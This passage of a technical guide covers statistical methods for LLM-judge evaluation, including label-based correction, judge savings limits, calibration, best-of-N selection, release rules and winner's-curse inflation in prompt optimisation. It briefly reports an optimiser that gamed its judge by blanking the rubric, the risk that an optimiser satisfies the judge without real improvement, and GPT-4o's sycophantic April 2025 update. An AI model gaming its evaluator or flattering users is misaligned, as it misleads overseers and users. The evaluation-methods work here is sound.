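When the labelled replies are a random sample of those being scored, this method is also more precise than the pass-rate correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the original version has the smaller variance in large samples. The method also did better in Fiedler's biology comparison, where the weighted version correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points when the true lead was 4.8. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals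 so much that both excluded the true value. Fiedler advises teams with judges this poor to make a weaker claim, whichever method they use.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels a judge can save at best. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels, a judge can make each label worth at most

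1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, however many replies it grades. They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, which makes the factor at most 2. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Labels and verdicts are both pass or fail.
- The team labels a uniform random sample.
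- The method is unbiased for every system, whatever errors the judge makes.
- The judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives good answers.

Dorner and colleagues use the last condition to express "no more capable", which makes sense when grading an answer is about as hard as writing one.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many labels a judge will save. Suppose 90% of an assistant's replies are good and the judge agrees with 90% of the labels. If all its errors are false rejects, it reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8. If they are split evenly between false accepts and false rejects, the factor is about 1.25. If the judge passes everything, it saves no labels.

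The agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge will rank systems correctly. With an agreement rate of A, a judge's average can be off by as much as 1 − A in either direction. If the errors run in opposite directions for two systems, a judge with 90% agreement can reverse a true difference of nearly 20 points.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In another MMLU test, Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's yes-or-no verdicts with the probability it assigned to the graded model's answer, calculated from its next-token probabilities. This raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 for models about as good as the judge or better.

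The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It is higher when grading is easier than answering, reaching 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model it grades. The refund team could try to make its judge this accurate by giving it the relevant policy clause and a reference answer, neither of which the assistant sees. Sharing the judge's error rates between versions also avoids the limit, because the new version then needs no labels, but this assumes the rates are the same for both.

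Lee and colleagues compared pass rates estimated by correcting judge scores with trusted labels against pass rates estimated from the same labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested would have made the corrected estimate more precise than the labels-only estimate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1 mini was enough to improve precision.

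### Which replies to label

A uniform random sample is the safest choice, since both the formulas and the limit assume one. Reviewers may prefer to label the replies that are hard for the judge to score. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes two ways to select them. One takes the items on which the model reports the lowest confidence. The other trains a second model to predict errors, then draws 10% of the sample uniformly and the rest in proportion to those predictions. Such samples are good for finding faults in a judge, but they contain too many errors to represent the whole set.

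The team can oversample some replies if it weights the results. Suppose the lenient judge passes 80% of the replies, and the team labels 100 that passed and 100 that failed. If 91 of the passed replies and 38 of the failed ones are good, the plain average of the labels is 64.5%, which is far too low. Weighting each group by its share of all replies gives 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.38, or about 80%.

Sampling by group can replace the more elaborate correction. If the team labels 160 of the replies that the lenient judge passed and 40 of those it failed, in proportion to the groups' sizes, the margin is ±4.8 points, the same as with the best weight in the earlier table. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by scores, and says that any further correction "should earn its place". *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026)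 covers cases where the judge is better on some kinds of reply than on others. It estimates the judge's error rates and the true pass rate together, and allows the error rates to vary between groups.

A judge's errors can cluster on a few questions, as they did in Zhu's study, so labelling one reply to each of 200 questions gives more information about the judge than labelling ten replies to each of 20.

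### When a calibration expires

Calibrating a judge means measuring its errors against trusted labels to correct its scores. The correction holds only for the conditions in which the team measured those errors.

| What changes | What happens to the labels | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings | They remain valid | Run the new judge on the labelled replies |
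| The assistant | They describe the old version's replies | Label a random sample of the new version's replies |
| The mix of customers' questions | They remain valid but no longer represent the whole | Label a random sample of recent replies |
| The refund policy or the grading criteria | Some are now wrong | Check and relabel the affected replies |

Providers can change a model without changing its name, so the team should also run the judge on the labelled replies at regular intervals. If the team has used those replies to improve the judge's prompt, it needs other labelled replies to measure the error rates, which would otherwise look too low.

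The two corrections give different results when the share of good replies changes. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad replies and never fails a good one. When 80% of replies are good, the judge overstates the pass rate by 2 points. If a run of harder questions lowers the share to 50%, the judge overstates the rate by 5 points and reports 55%. Prediction-powered inference with labels collected at the 80% share still subtracts 2 points and gives 53%. The pass-rate correction gives (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90, which is the correct 50%.

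Lee and colleagues prefer the pass-rate correction for this reason. But it depends on the error rates staying the same, and harder questions may well produce mistakes that are harder to spot. Reusing old labels is easiest to defend when tracking one version over a short period. To compare two versions, the team should label a fresh random sample from each.

### Choosing between answers to one question

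Correcting the average score does not make the judge better at telling which of two replies is better. This matters if the shop has its assistant draft four replies to each customer and lets the judge pick which to send.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this kind of choice on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. Over all the answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many teams would accept. To measure how useful the judge's choices were, Landesberg calculated

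recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

Recovery was only 21.0%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time.

The overall correlation is misleading because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge can match those differences without being able to tell which of four answers to one prompt is best. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

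Across five other judges, rescaling the scores without reordering the answers raised the overall correlation by about 23% but barely changed the share of the possible gain recovered (−0.3 points), because the top-scoring answer usually stays on top. The judges differed widely. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 18.6%.

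Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly worked much better than comparing their separate scores. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflated both recovery figures. In a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately once Landesberg accounted for the computation each method used.

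Bad answers in a test can also make a judge seem better at choosing between similar answers than it is. When Landesberg added them to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at this. The shop should therefore test its judge on sets of drafts from its own assistant, which will usually be similar. A good overall correlation may still be enough for comparing the average quality of two versions, provided the judge isn't biased towards one of them.

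## Rules for turning the evidence into a decision

The refund team has coded results, judged results and repeated runs for both versions of its assistant, and must now choose one version. It could average the results, let a failed check block the release, set a minimum for each kind of evidence, or ask people to decide when the evidence conflicts. The table applies a simple form of each rule to the two earlier cases. In both cases, the share of items passed rose from 80% to 84%. In case A, coded and judged results both improved. In case B, judged passes rose from 88 to 108 of 120, but coded passes fell from 72 to 60 of 80.

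| Rule | Release the new version if | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | It passes more of the 200 items | Release | Release |
| Veto | It passes more items and no fewer coded checks | Release | Keep the old version |
| Thresholds | It passes at least 90% of coded checks and 75% of judged replies | Release | Keep the old version |
| Referral | Both kinds of result improve; if they conflict, people decide | Release | People decide |

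In case B, averaging and the veto favor different versions, because only averaging lets 20 more good replies make up for 12 more wrong dates, amounts and yes-or-no answers.

All four rules treat the counts as exact, which can lead to wrong decisions. If a new version is just as good as the old one, chance alone will give it fewer coded passes nearly half the time, so a veto on any fall would block many harmless releases. The team should allow a small margin, which the fall of 12 in case B would still exceed. Chance also makes it harder to tell whether a version meets a threshold. For 76 passes out of 80, the 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 98%, so even case A does not clearly meet the 90% threshold. With the same pass rate in a larger sample, 190 out of 200, the interval would start at 91%.

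The old version also misses the threshold for judged replies, at 73%, so a team that uses thresholds has to decide in advance what to do when no version qualifies.

### Choosing the weights

Counting every item equally gives the coded checks a weight of 0.4, because they cover 80 of the 200 items. If their weight is w, the new version's lead in case B, in percentage points, is

16.7(1 − w) − 15w

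The new version's lead is 4 points at w = 0.4 and disappears at about w = 0.53. The team could raise w past that point without noticing. If it had written 160 coded questions instead of 80 and the pass rates had stayed the same, the old version would have won by 82.9% to 81.4%.

One way to handle this is to try a range of weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares options on four criteria, accepts a result only if every permitted weighting supports it, and sends the rest to review. Suppose one answer wins on three criteria and loses on the fourth. If the fourth can have any weight, it may outweigh the other three, so a person has to decide. If every criterion must have a weight above one sixth, the fourth always has less than half the total and the answer wins. The refund team could ask its members what weight they would give the coded checks. If their answers range from 0.3 to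 0.7, the average cannot settle case B.

Research is mixed on whether better weights make judges more accurate. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a model compare the importance of criteria in pairs and used the results as weights. These weights predicted preferences up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights. But when *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested different ways of combining the same criteria and verdicts, none was consistently better. A team with limited time will probably gain more from improving its criteria than from adjusting the weights.

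### When a failed check overrides the judge

If clarity, politeness, completeness and accuracy are weighted equally, a reply that gives the wrong deadline can still score 75%. With a veto on wrong deadlines, that reply would fail.

Even a simple veto can change a result greatly. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) had three versions of a small Qwen model answer each of 421 programming problems 128 times. A larger Qwen model judged the code by reading it, without running it. For the two versions with extra training, about two thirds of the answers were not valid Python, mostly because of a stray closing bracket. The table shows how often at least one of the 128 answers passed.

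| Requirement | Original model | One of the retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| The judge approves the answer | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| The judge approves it and it is valid Python | 97.15% | 66.51% |
| It passes tests when run | 44.18% | 28.27% |

The judge approved 60.56% of the retrained model's invalid answers, so the retrained model scored almost the same as the original. Checking whether answers were valid Python revealed the damage without lowering the original model's score. Fetanat could not find the cause, and this single incident does not show how often such failures occur.

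The last row also shows the danger of a veto. Many of the test problems did not tell the model what to name its function, so a correct program failed if its function name differed from the one the tests expected. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's score on those problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. A team that used the original tests as a veto would have rejected many correct programs.

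False rejects also add up across checks. If a reply must pass eight independent checks and each wrongly rejects 2% of good replies, about 15% of good replies will fail. The refund team should keep vetoes for serious errors, such as promising money the customer is not owed, and measure each check's false rejects before giving it a veto.

A deterministic check can contradict a judge even when the judge's evidence looks strong. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) tested a set of coding instructions inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper. A judge's scores rose steadily as the researchers added parts of the instructions. Regrading five results gave almost identical scores, and a second judge largely agreed on six. But when the researchers ran code written by a strong model, they found no matching gain in correctness. They based all their conclusions about correctness on running the code.

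A scoring system can also combine vetoes with weights. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 software tasks, does this in three ways:

- Failing a basic condition, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, gives a score of zero.
- Failing a requirement that the task's author marked as essential caps the score below full credit.
- The other criteria earn partial credit according to their weights.

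Judges have little influence on these scores because they grade criteria in only ten tasks, with 0.85% of the total weight. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates advice for industrial settings, goes further and gives no total score to advice that fails a basic condition. It recommends reporting every failed check, so readers can see why the advice was ruled out.

### Limiting what a judge can overrule

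A judge can also choose which of several answers to use. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) gave the same judge different amounts of authority over the same candidate answers. With full authority, the judge always chose the final answer. Under a restricted rule for questions about documents, the system used the most common answer by default. The judge's preferred answer replaced it only if that answer appeared word for word in the documents and the most common one did not. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly derived answer that did.

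| Share of answers correct | 30 document questions | 300 document questions | 500 school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 20.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |
| Judge with full authority | 10.0% | 15.7% | 56.8% |
| Restricted rule | 26.7% | 17.3% | 58.2% |

On the 30 questions, the judge with full authority got three fewer right than majority voting (10 points worse), and the restricted rule got two more right (6.7 points better). Chance could easily explain the restricted rule's gain (p = 0.5). In the larger tests, the restricted rule scored only about 1.5 points higher than the judge.

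Zhang and colleagues attribute the swing on the 30 questions entirely to the rule, but the rule could also choose newly derived answers that were not available to the vote or the judge. Four of its 30 final answers were of this kind. On the maths problems, the rule took a newly derived answer if the software could read and check it and the most common answer otherwise, so it never used the judge's preference. On the 30 questions, the rule never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one, but the majority was right on only six of them.

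The idea is still useful for the refund assistant. If a judge picks which of four drafts to send, code can first remove any draft whose deadline or amount conflicts with the shop's records, so that the judge cannot choose a courteous draft with the wrong date.

### An acceptance rule in daily use

Scoring errors do more damage when software acts on the scores automatically. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of running a system in which a model, the optimiser, rewrites prompts and keeps the changes that score best. The work covered ten test suites, nine for reviewing contracts and compliance and one for code quality.

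In an early version, the optimiser was tuning the prompt for a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. It replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began returning text without ratings. The program that read the ratings recorded a 3 whenever it found none. Since the reference scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The system adopted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it.

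The code that made this decision was deterministic, so using code to make a decision does not by itself make the decision sound. The refund team's software should record an unreadable verdict as missing, never as a default score, and stop the evaluation if too many verdicts are missing. It should not count missing verdicts as zero either. In another of Wahi's examples, a new prompt produced correct findings in a list instead of the expected format, and the scoring program crashed.

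Wahi's later system applies a change p to a prompt S only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M is 1 if the change passes every coded check. These checks limit the number of edits, confirm that the software can still read the prompt, and look for instructions to read files or run commands. T is 1 if a judge approves the wording of the change. R is the system's pass rate on the test items. The judge can reject a change that passed the coded checks but cannot approve one that failed them.

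Over about fifty rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejected or reversed changes. Six of them had passed the coded checks and the judge's review, then made results worse. One cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge had seen only the text of the change, so the test run gave the first evidence of its effect. The total of 13 slightly overstates the system's success because it includes the placeholder prompt that the early version had adopted. Some rejections also occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per change, while the coded check allowed only one.

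Several weaknesses remain:

- The optimiser can revise a rejected change up to three times and sees the judge's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the judge without improving the prompt.
- The search for forbidden instructions finds only wordings that its author expected.
- No coded check corrects a judge's sense of what is serious. One judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon.

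Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by no more than one case, but one case in a suite of 17 is about 6 percentage points. The rule could therefore reject a harmless change or keep a slightly harmful one by chance. The report shows what the vetoes stopped, but Wahi did not run the same suites without them, so we don't know how much they improved the final prompts.

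### Reporting coded and judged results separately

Setting thresholds requires a separate result for each kind of evidence. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports results this way for 600 office and technical tasks in which an AI agent receives wrong or outdated information from other agents. Code grades 1,147 of the required checks and a judge grades 2,137.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
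|---|---|---|
| Judged checks passed | 58.4% | 55.5% |
| Coded checks passed | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| Average share of checks passed per task | 59.6% | 58.1% |
| Tasks with every required check passed | 20.8% | 20.3% |

The models look almost equal in the last two rows, but the first two show that each was better on one kind of check. Lai and colleagues also report that Gemini ran out of steps before reaching 10.8% of the judged checks, compared with 1.1% for Claude. Of the judged checks each model reached, Gemini passed 62.2% and Claude passed 59.1%. A developer using Gemini might therefore gain more from allowing extra steps than from improving its writing. Raising the limit from 20 steps to 40 increased the share of tasks Gemini passed from 20.3% to 27.2%.

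Requiring every check to pass can also change a ranking. Kimi K3 passed 21.8% of tasks under this rule, one percentage point more than Claude Sonnet 5, although its average share of checks passed was 3.7 points lower. The one-point lead is well within the margin of error, so it is no reason to prefer Kimi.

The judge graded each judged check three times, and the majority verdict counted. About 97.5% of the verdicts were unanimous. Lai and colleagues recalculated the results with all 479 split verdicts reversed, in the direction least favourable to their conclusions. No model's pass rate moved by more than 2.33 points, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. The refund team can do the same calculation with little effort. In case A, reversing the 40 possible two-to-one votes would leave only 52 judged passes.

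The calculation does not cover mistakes that the judge makes every time, and Lai and colleagues did not have people check its verdicts.

### When judges or runs disagree

A team can send split verdicts to human reviewers. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that process sound and video, uses five judges and has people review every 3–2 split. These splits made up 8.3% to 11.6% of cases, depending on the question. At those rates, the refund team would have to read 10 to 14 of its 120 judged replies. It would also have to read a random sample of the unanimous ones to catch mistakes that all the judges made.

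If there are too many splits for people to read, the team has to choose a default. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026), which describes a benchmark for identifying job skills in text, resolves them in favor of the lower grade. For its two most subjective questions, a second judge from a different model family re-examined 31,557 pairs that had passed the earlier stages. It could lower grades but not raise them, and it lowered 6,449 (about 20%). Because the second judge looked only at these pairs, it added about 1% to the number of judge calls.

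MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schools, alerts an analyst to a response only if a judge fails it on every run. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) explains that false alarms were overwhelming the company's analysts. In six months, its judges had failed 140,000 of 2.5 million responses, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of those failures. The company now has 21 evaluators, each looking for one kind of problem, such as excessive praise. An evaluator runs the same judge up to five times and stops at the first pass, which keeps costs low. The company still records responses that failed at least once before passing.

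Suppose an alert requires every run to fail the response, and the runs are independent. If a judge wrongly fails a good response on 10% of runs, three runs will produce a false alert only 0.1% of the time. But a bad response that the judge fails on 80% of runs will produce an alert only 51% of the time with three runs and 33% with five. Rohlfs and colleagues accept these missed errors because the alerts guide later product changes, while other systems protect students in real time. They warn that the rule would not suit front-line moderation. It would also be a poor choice for checking refund promises, where missing an error can cost more than a false alarm.

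On 2,482 test cases, the number of alerts fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real problems found rose from 24 to 43. The share of alerts that were real problems therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The evaluators also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures, but the company had designed those failures to be obvious, so this result is little evidence of how well the evaluators catch borderline problems.

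Besides adopting unanimous voting, MagicSchool rewrote many of the rubrics and chose different judge models. The reading-level evaluator went from failing 11.28% of test cases to failing none with a single run, so repetition did not contribute to that improvement. The company also used the same 2,482 cases to choose the settings and to report the results, which can make the results look too good. It reviewed the earlier alerts partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, so the two precision figures are not fully comparable.

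### When separation goes too far

Reporting results separately is different from hiding information from the judge. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested whether a judge does better if it first writes down the evidence and then decides from that record alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each compared 1,500 pairs of answers using four methods, in both orders, for a total of 24,000 judgements.

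| Agreement with human preferences | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| List evidence and decide with the answers visible | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| List evidence, then decide from the list alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Assess each answer separately, then compare the assessments | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Asking the judge for evidence did no measurable harm, but agreement fell by 4.3 and 5.6 points when the judge decided from the evidence alone, without the answers visible. Its verdict was also 8 to 9.5 points more likely to change when the answers swapped places. A written record can leave out a detail that matters, and the judge cannot check it against the answers. The experiment changed several things at once, including the number of calls, so Singh cannot be sure that the missing answers caused the drop. The refund team can store the evidence for later review,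 but the judge should still see the full replies when it decides.

The order in which a judge writes its reasons and score may also matter. When Wahi had the code-quality judge give its reasons first, exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five out of 54 software directories. A model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

Splitting a decision into separate criteria can also make it worse. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested how well models decide which research papers belong in a literature review. Calculating the decision from the model's verdict on each criterion was stricter than asking for an overall decision but no more precise, and the share of relevant papers found fell from 0.41 to 0.38. If a paper has to meet every criterion, one mistaken verdict is enough to exclude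 it, whereas a model making an overall decision can give a doubtful criterion less weight. The refund team should therefore test both methods against trusted labels before making every judged criterion a requirement.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Sometimes every formal test favours a release and the only evidence against it is a person's doubt. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

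According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations of a model update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no release test. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

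Averaging the evidence would have led to the same decision. A veto or a threshold on the existing tests would have too, because none of those tests measured the problem. Of the four rules, only referral could have stopped the release, and only if the testers' doubts had been enough to delay it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns, even when user tests look good.

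That commitment could block many good releases if any vague concern were enough to stop one. It is hard to estimate how many, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A short delay to investigate is a reasonable compromise. For example, if a reviewer feels that a new refund assistant gives in too easily, the team could write 20 conversations in which a customer angrily demands a refund that the policy does not allow, run the old and new versions on them several times, and use code to count how often each version issues the refund.

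## Choosing a system on the same data that reports its score

Suppose the refund team writes ten versions of its assistant's prompt, runs each on the same 200 questions and releases the one with the highest score. That score is probably too high, even if every verdict is correct, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The 200 questions are only a sample of what customers ask, so each score depends partly on luck, and the top-scoring version was probably luckier than most.

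This problem can occur without any training on the test questions. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that it arises whenever someone compares several options on one set of labelled data and then reports the winner's score on that set. The items a team uses to choose a version are its selection set. A confirmation set contains items that the team keeps out of that choice and uses to measure the chosen version.

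### How large the effect is

Suppose all ten versions would answer 70% of customers' questions correctly. On 200 random questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 0.032. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winner scores about

0.70 + 1.54 × 0.032 = 0.75

A version picked before the test would score that high only about 7% of the time. The team would think it had found a version five points better than average, but customers would notice no difference.

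The table gives the average overstatement, in percentage points, for other numbers of equally good versions.

| Items in the selection set | 2 versions | 10 versions | 50 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| 800 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Real versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer tends to select a better one. If the ten true accuracies have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer on 200 items will on average score 76.8% and have a true accuracy of 73.1%. The team was right to pick it, but more than half of its lead over the average version is luck.

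### Why shared items change the effect

The errors would be independent if each version answered its own 200 questions. When all ten answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises every score together, and luck that all the versions share cannot decide which of them wins. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the average overstatement is

1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

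With ρ = 0.5, the winner of the ten equal versions scores about 73.5% instead of 75%. With ρ = 0.9, which is plausible for prompts that differ by a few words, it scores about 71.6%. The team can estimate ρ by correlating two versions' verdicts across the items. Shared luck still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

Comparing the new versions with the old one adds another shared error. Each new version's gain is its own score minus the old version's, so if the old version scored too low by chance on these questions, all ten gains are too large. This error averages zero on a new set of questions, but not if the team chose the old version for its high score on the same questions, because that score was probably too high by chance.

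### Keeping a change if it scores better

Software that rewrites prompts, like Wahi's optimiser, makes this kind of choice repeatedly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, modelled a loop that scores several changes on a small set of items and keeps the best one if it beats the current prompt. They also measured how far the reported progress differed from real progress.

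In their model, a candidate's measured gain is its true gain plus an error that all candidates share and an error of its own. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and e the standard deviation of their own errors. On fresh items, the best-scoring of four candidates overstates its gain by an average of

1.03 × e² / √(s² + e²)

The variance e² is inversely proportional to the number of items. If s is 7 points, which is typical of their experiments, and e is, for illustration, 7 points on 16 items, the overstatement is about 5 points. On 256 items, e falls to about 1.8 points and the overstatement to less than half a point.

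The overstatement grows when most changes do harm and the system accepts only those that appear to help. Suppose a change makes the assistant 5 points worse, and the measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases its measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points too high.

#### Results on 600 held-out items

In the main experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their own prompts for up to 20 rounds, with four candidates in each round. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also scored prompts on 600 held-out items that the loop never used to choose between them. They define inflation as the score on the selection set minus the accuracy on the held-out items. Code graded every answer, so biased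 judges could not have caused any of the inflation.

In runs that scored every candidate this way, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task.

The model predicted the average overstatement of gains well for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. But some individual predictions were far off, in both directions. For the smaller model on TREC, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the observed was 1.9; on Banking77, they were 7.0 and 12.9.

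The fresh-item model doesn't fit later rounds, because the loop keeps using the same items. A prompt that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and each new candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. With 16 items, changes accepted against an already selected prompt overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 under the fresh-item model, which is consistent with lock-in. The total inflation still built up over the run.

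Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered study with eight runs in each setting. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the final prompts improved on held-out items and how much their selection scores were inflated.

| Task and model size | Gain, 16 selection items | Inflation, 16 items | Gain, 256 selection items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
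| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation fell from 13–20 points to 1–5 points. The fall was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The larger set also produced better prompts on TREC, using 16 times as much evaluation, but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

The problem also occurs with competent starting prompts and other optimisation loops. Hu and Tang had a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, refine an already competent instruction. They also tested GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser that picks its final prompt by its score on a validation set. With 16 selection items, they got these results:

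| | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refining a competent prompt, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Refining a competent prompt, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 items, GEPA's reported and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. These figures are for the scores GEPA uses internally. The paper that introduced GEPA reported accuracy on separate test sets, so its published gains don't have this fault.

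#### Stricter acceptance rules

An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang compared the simple "greedy" rule, which accepts the top candidate if its measured gain is above zero, with three stricter ones:

- McNemar's test accepts the top candidate only if its lead over the current prompt is statistically significant.
- Select-then-confirm picks the top candidate on half the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
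- A Bayesian rule uses the typical effects of changes in a pilot run to estimate each candidate's true gain, and accepts the best one if both its estimated and measured gains are positive.

None of these acceptance rules produced reliably better prompts than greedy over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points below greedy on average (p = 0.06) and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below (p = 0.19). On TREC, McNemar's test finished 7.4 points below greedy with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one. It rejected nearly every change. In eight runs with the smaller model it accepted two, while greedy accepted 22, most of which were real improvements.

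A small benefit is still possible. Hu and Tang calculated that the comparison with the Bayesian rule had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement, so it could easily have missed a 1-point improvement. All the stricter rules also had to work with the same 16 items, which limited the information they could use.

#### Checking the gain on fresh items

Greedy choice can therefore be a reasonable way to search, as long as nobody reports the score it produces. To test alternatives for reporting, Hu and Tang compared several estimates of a loop's total gain with the gain on 300 held-out items, across 151 runs with 16 selection items. The average true gain was 6.2 points.

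| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's own scores, with each winner's lead reduced to allow for luck | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The last column is the root-mean-square error, in points. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 fresh items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget, and removed the bias. But a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, roughly the size of the gain it was meant to measure. Some of that error comes from the 300 reference items, which are also a sample. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving a gain of a few points takes a few hundred fresh items.

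The experiments covered short instructions and small models. Tasks where an agent's results vary from run to run add more noise, which should make the winner's curse worse if the noise differs between candidates.

### Confirmation sets

The simplest remedy for the refund team is to set some questions aside before it starts writing prompts. Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the labelled items into three parts. A team uses 10% to 20% to explore, reading errors and rewriting prompts. It then fixes a list of candidates and compares them on 40% to 60%. Finally, it scores the winner once on the remaining 20% to 30%. With 400 questions, that could mean 60 for exploring, 220 for comparing candidates and 120 for the final score.

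Testing on a separate confirmation set gives a less precise estimate because it uses fewer questions. If the old and new versions get different verdicts on 12% of questions, as in one of the earlier paired examples, the 95% margin for the difference between them is about ±6 points with 120 confirmation questions. A measured gain of 4 points would need about 280 questions for its interval to exclude zero. The team should run both versions on the confirmation set, because the old version's earlier score may be inflated too.

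A confirmation set works only while its results don't influence the choice of system. If the winner scores poorly and the team edits the prompt and tries again on the same 120 questions, those questions become a second selection set. The team should therefore decide beforehand what to do if the winner fails. The safest plan is to keep the old version until the team has new questions.

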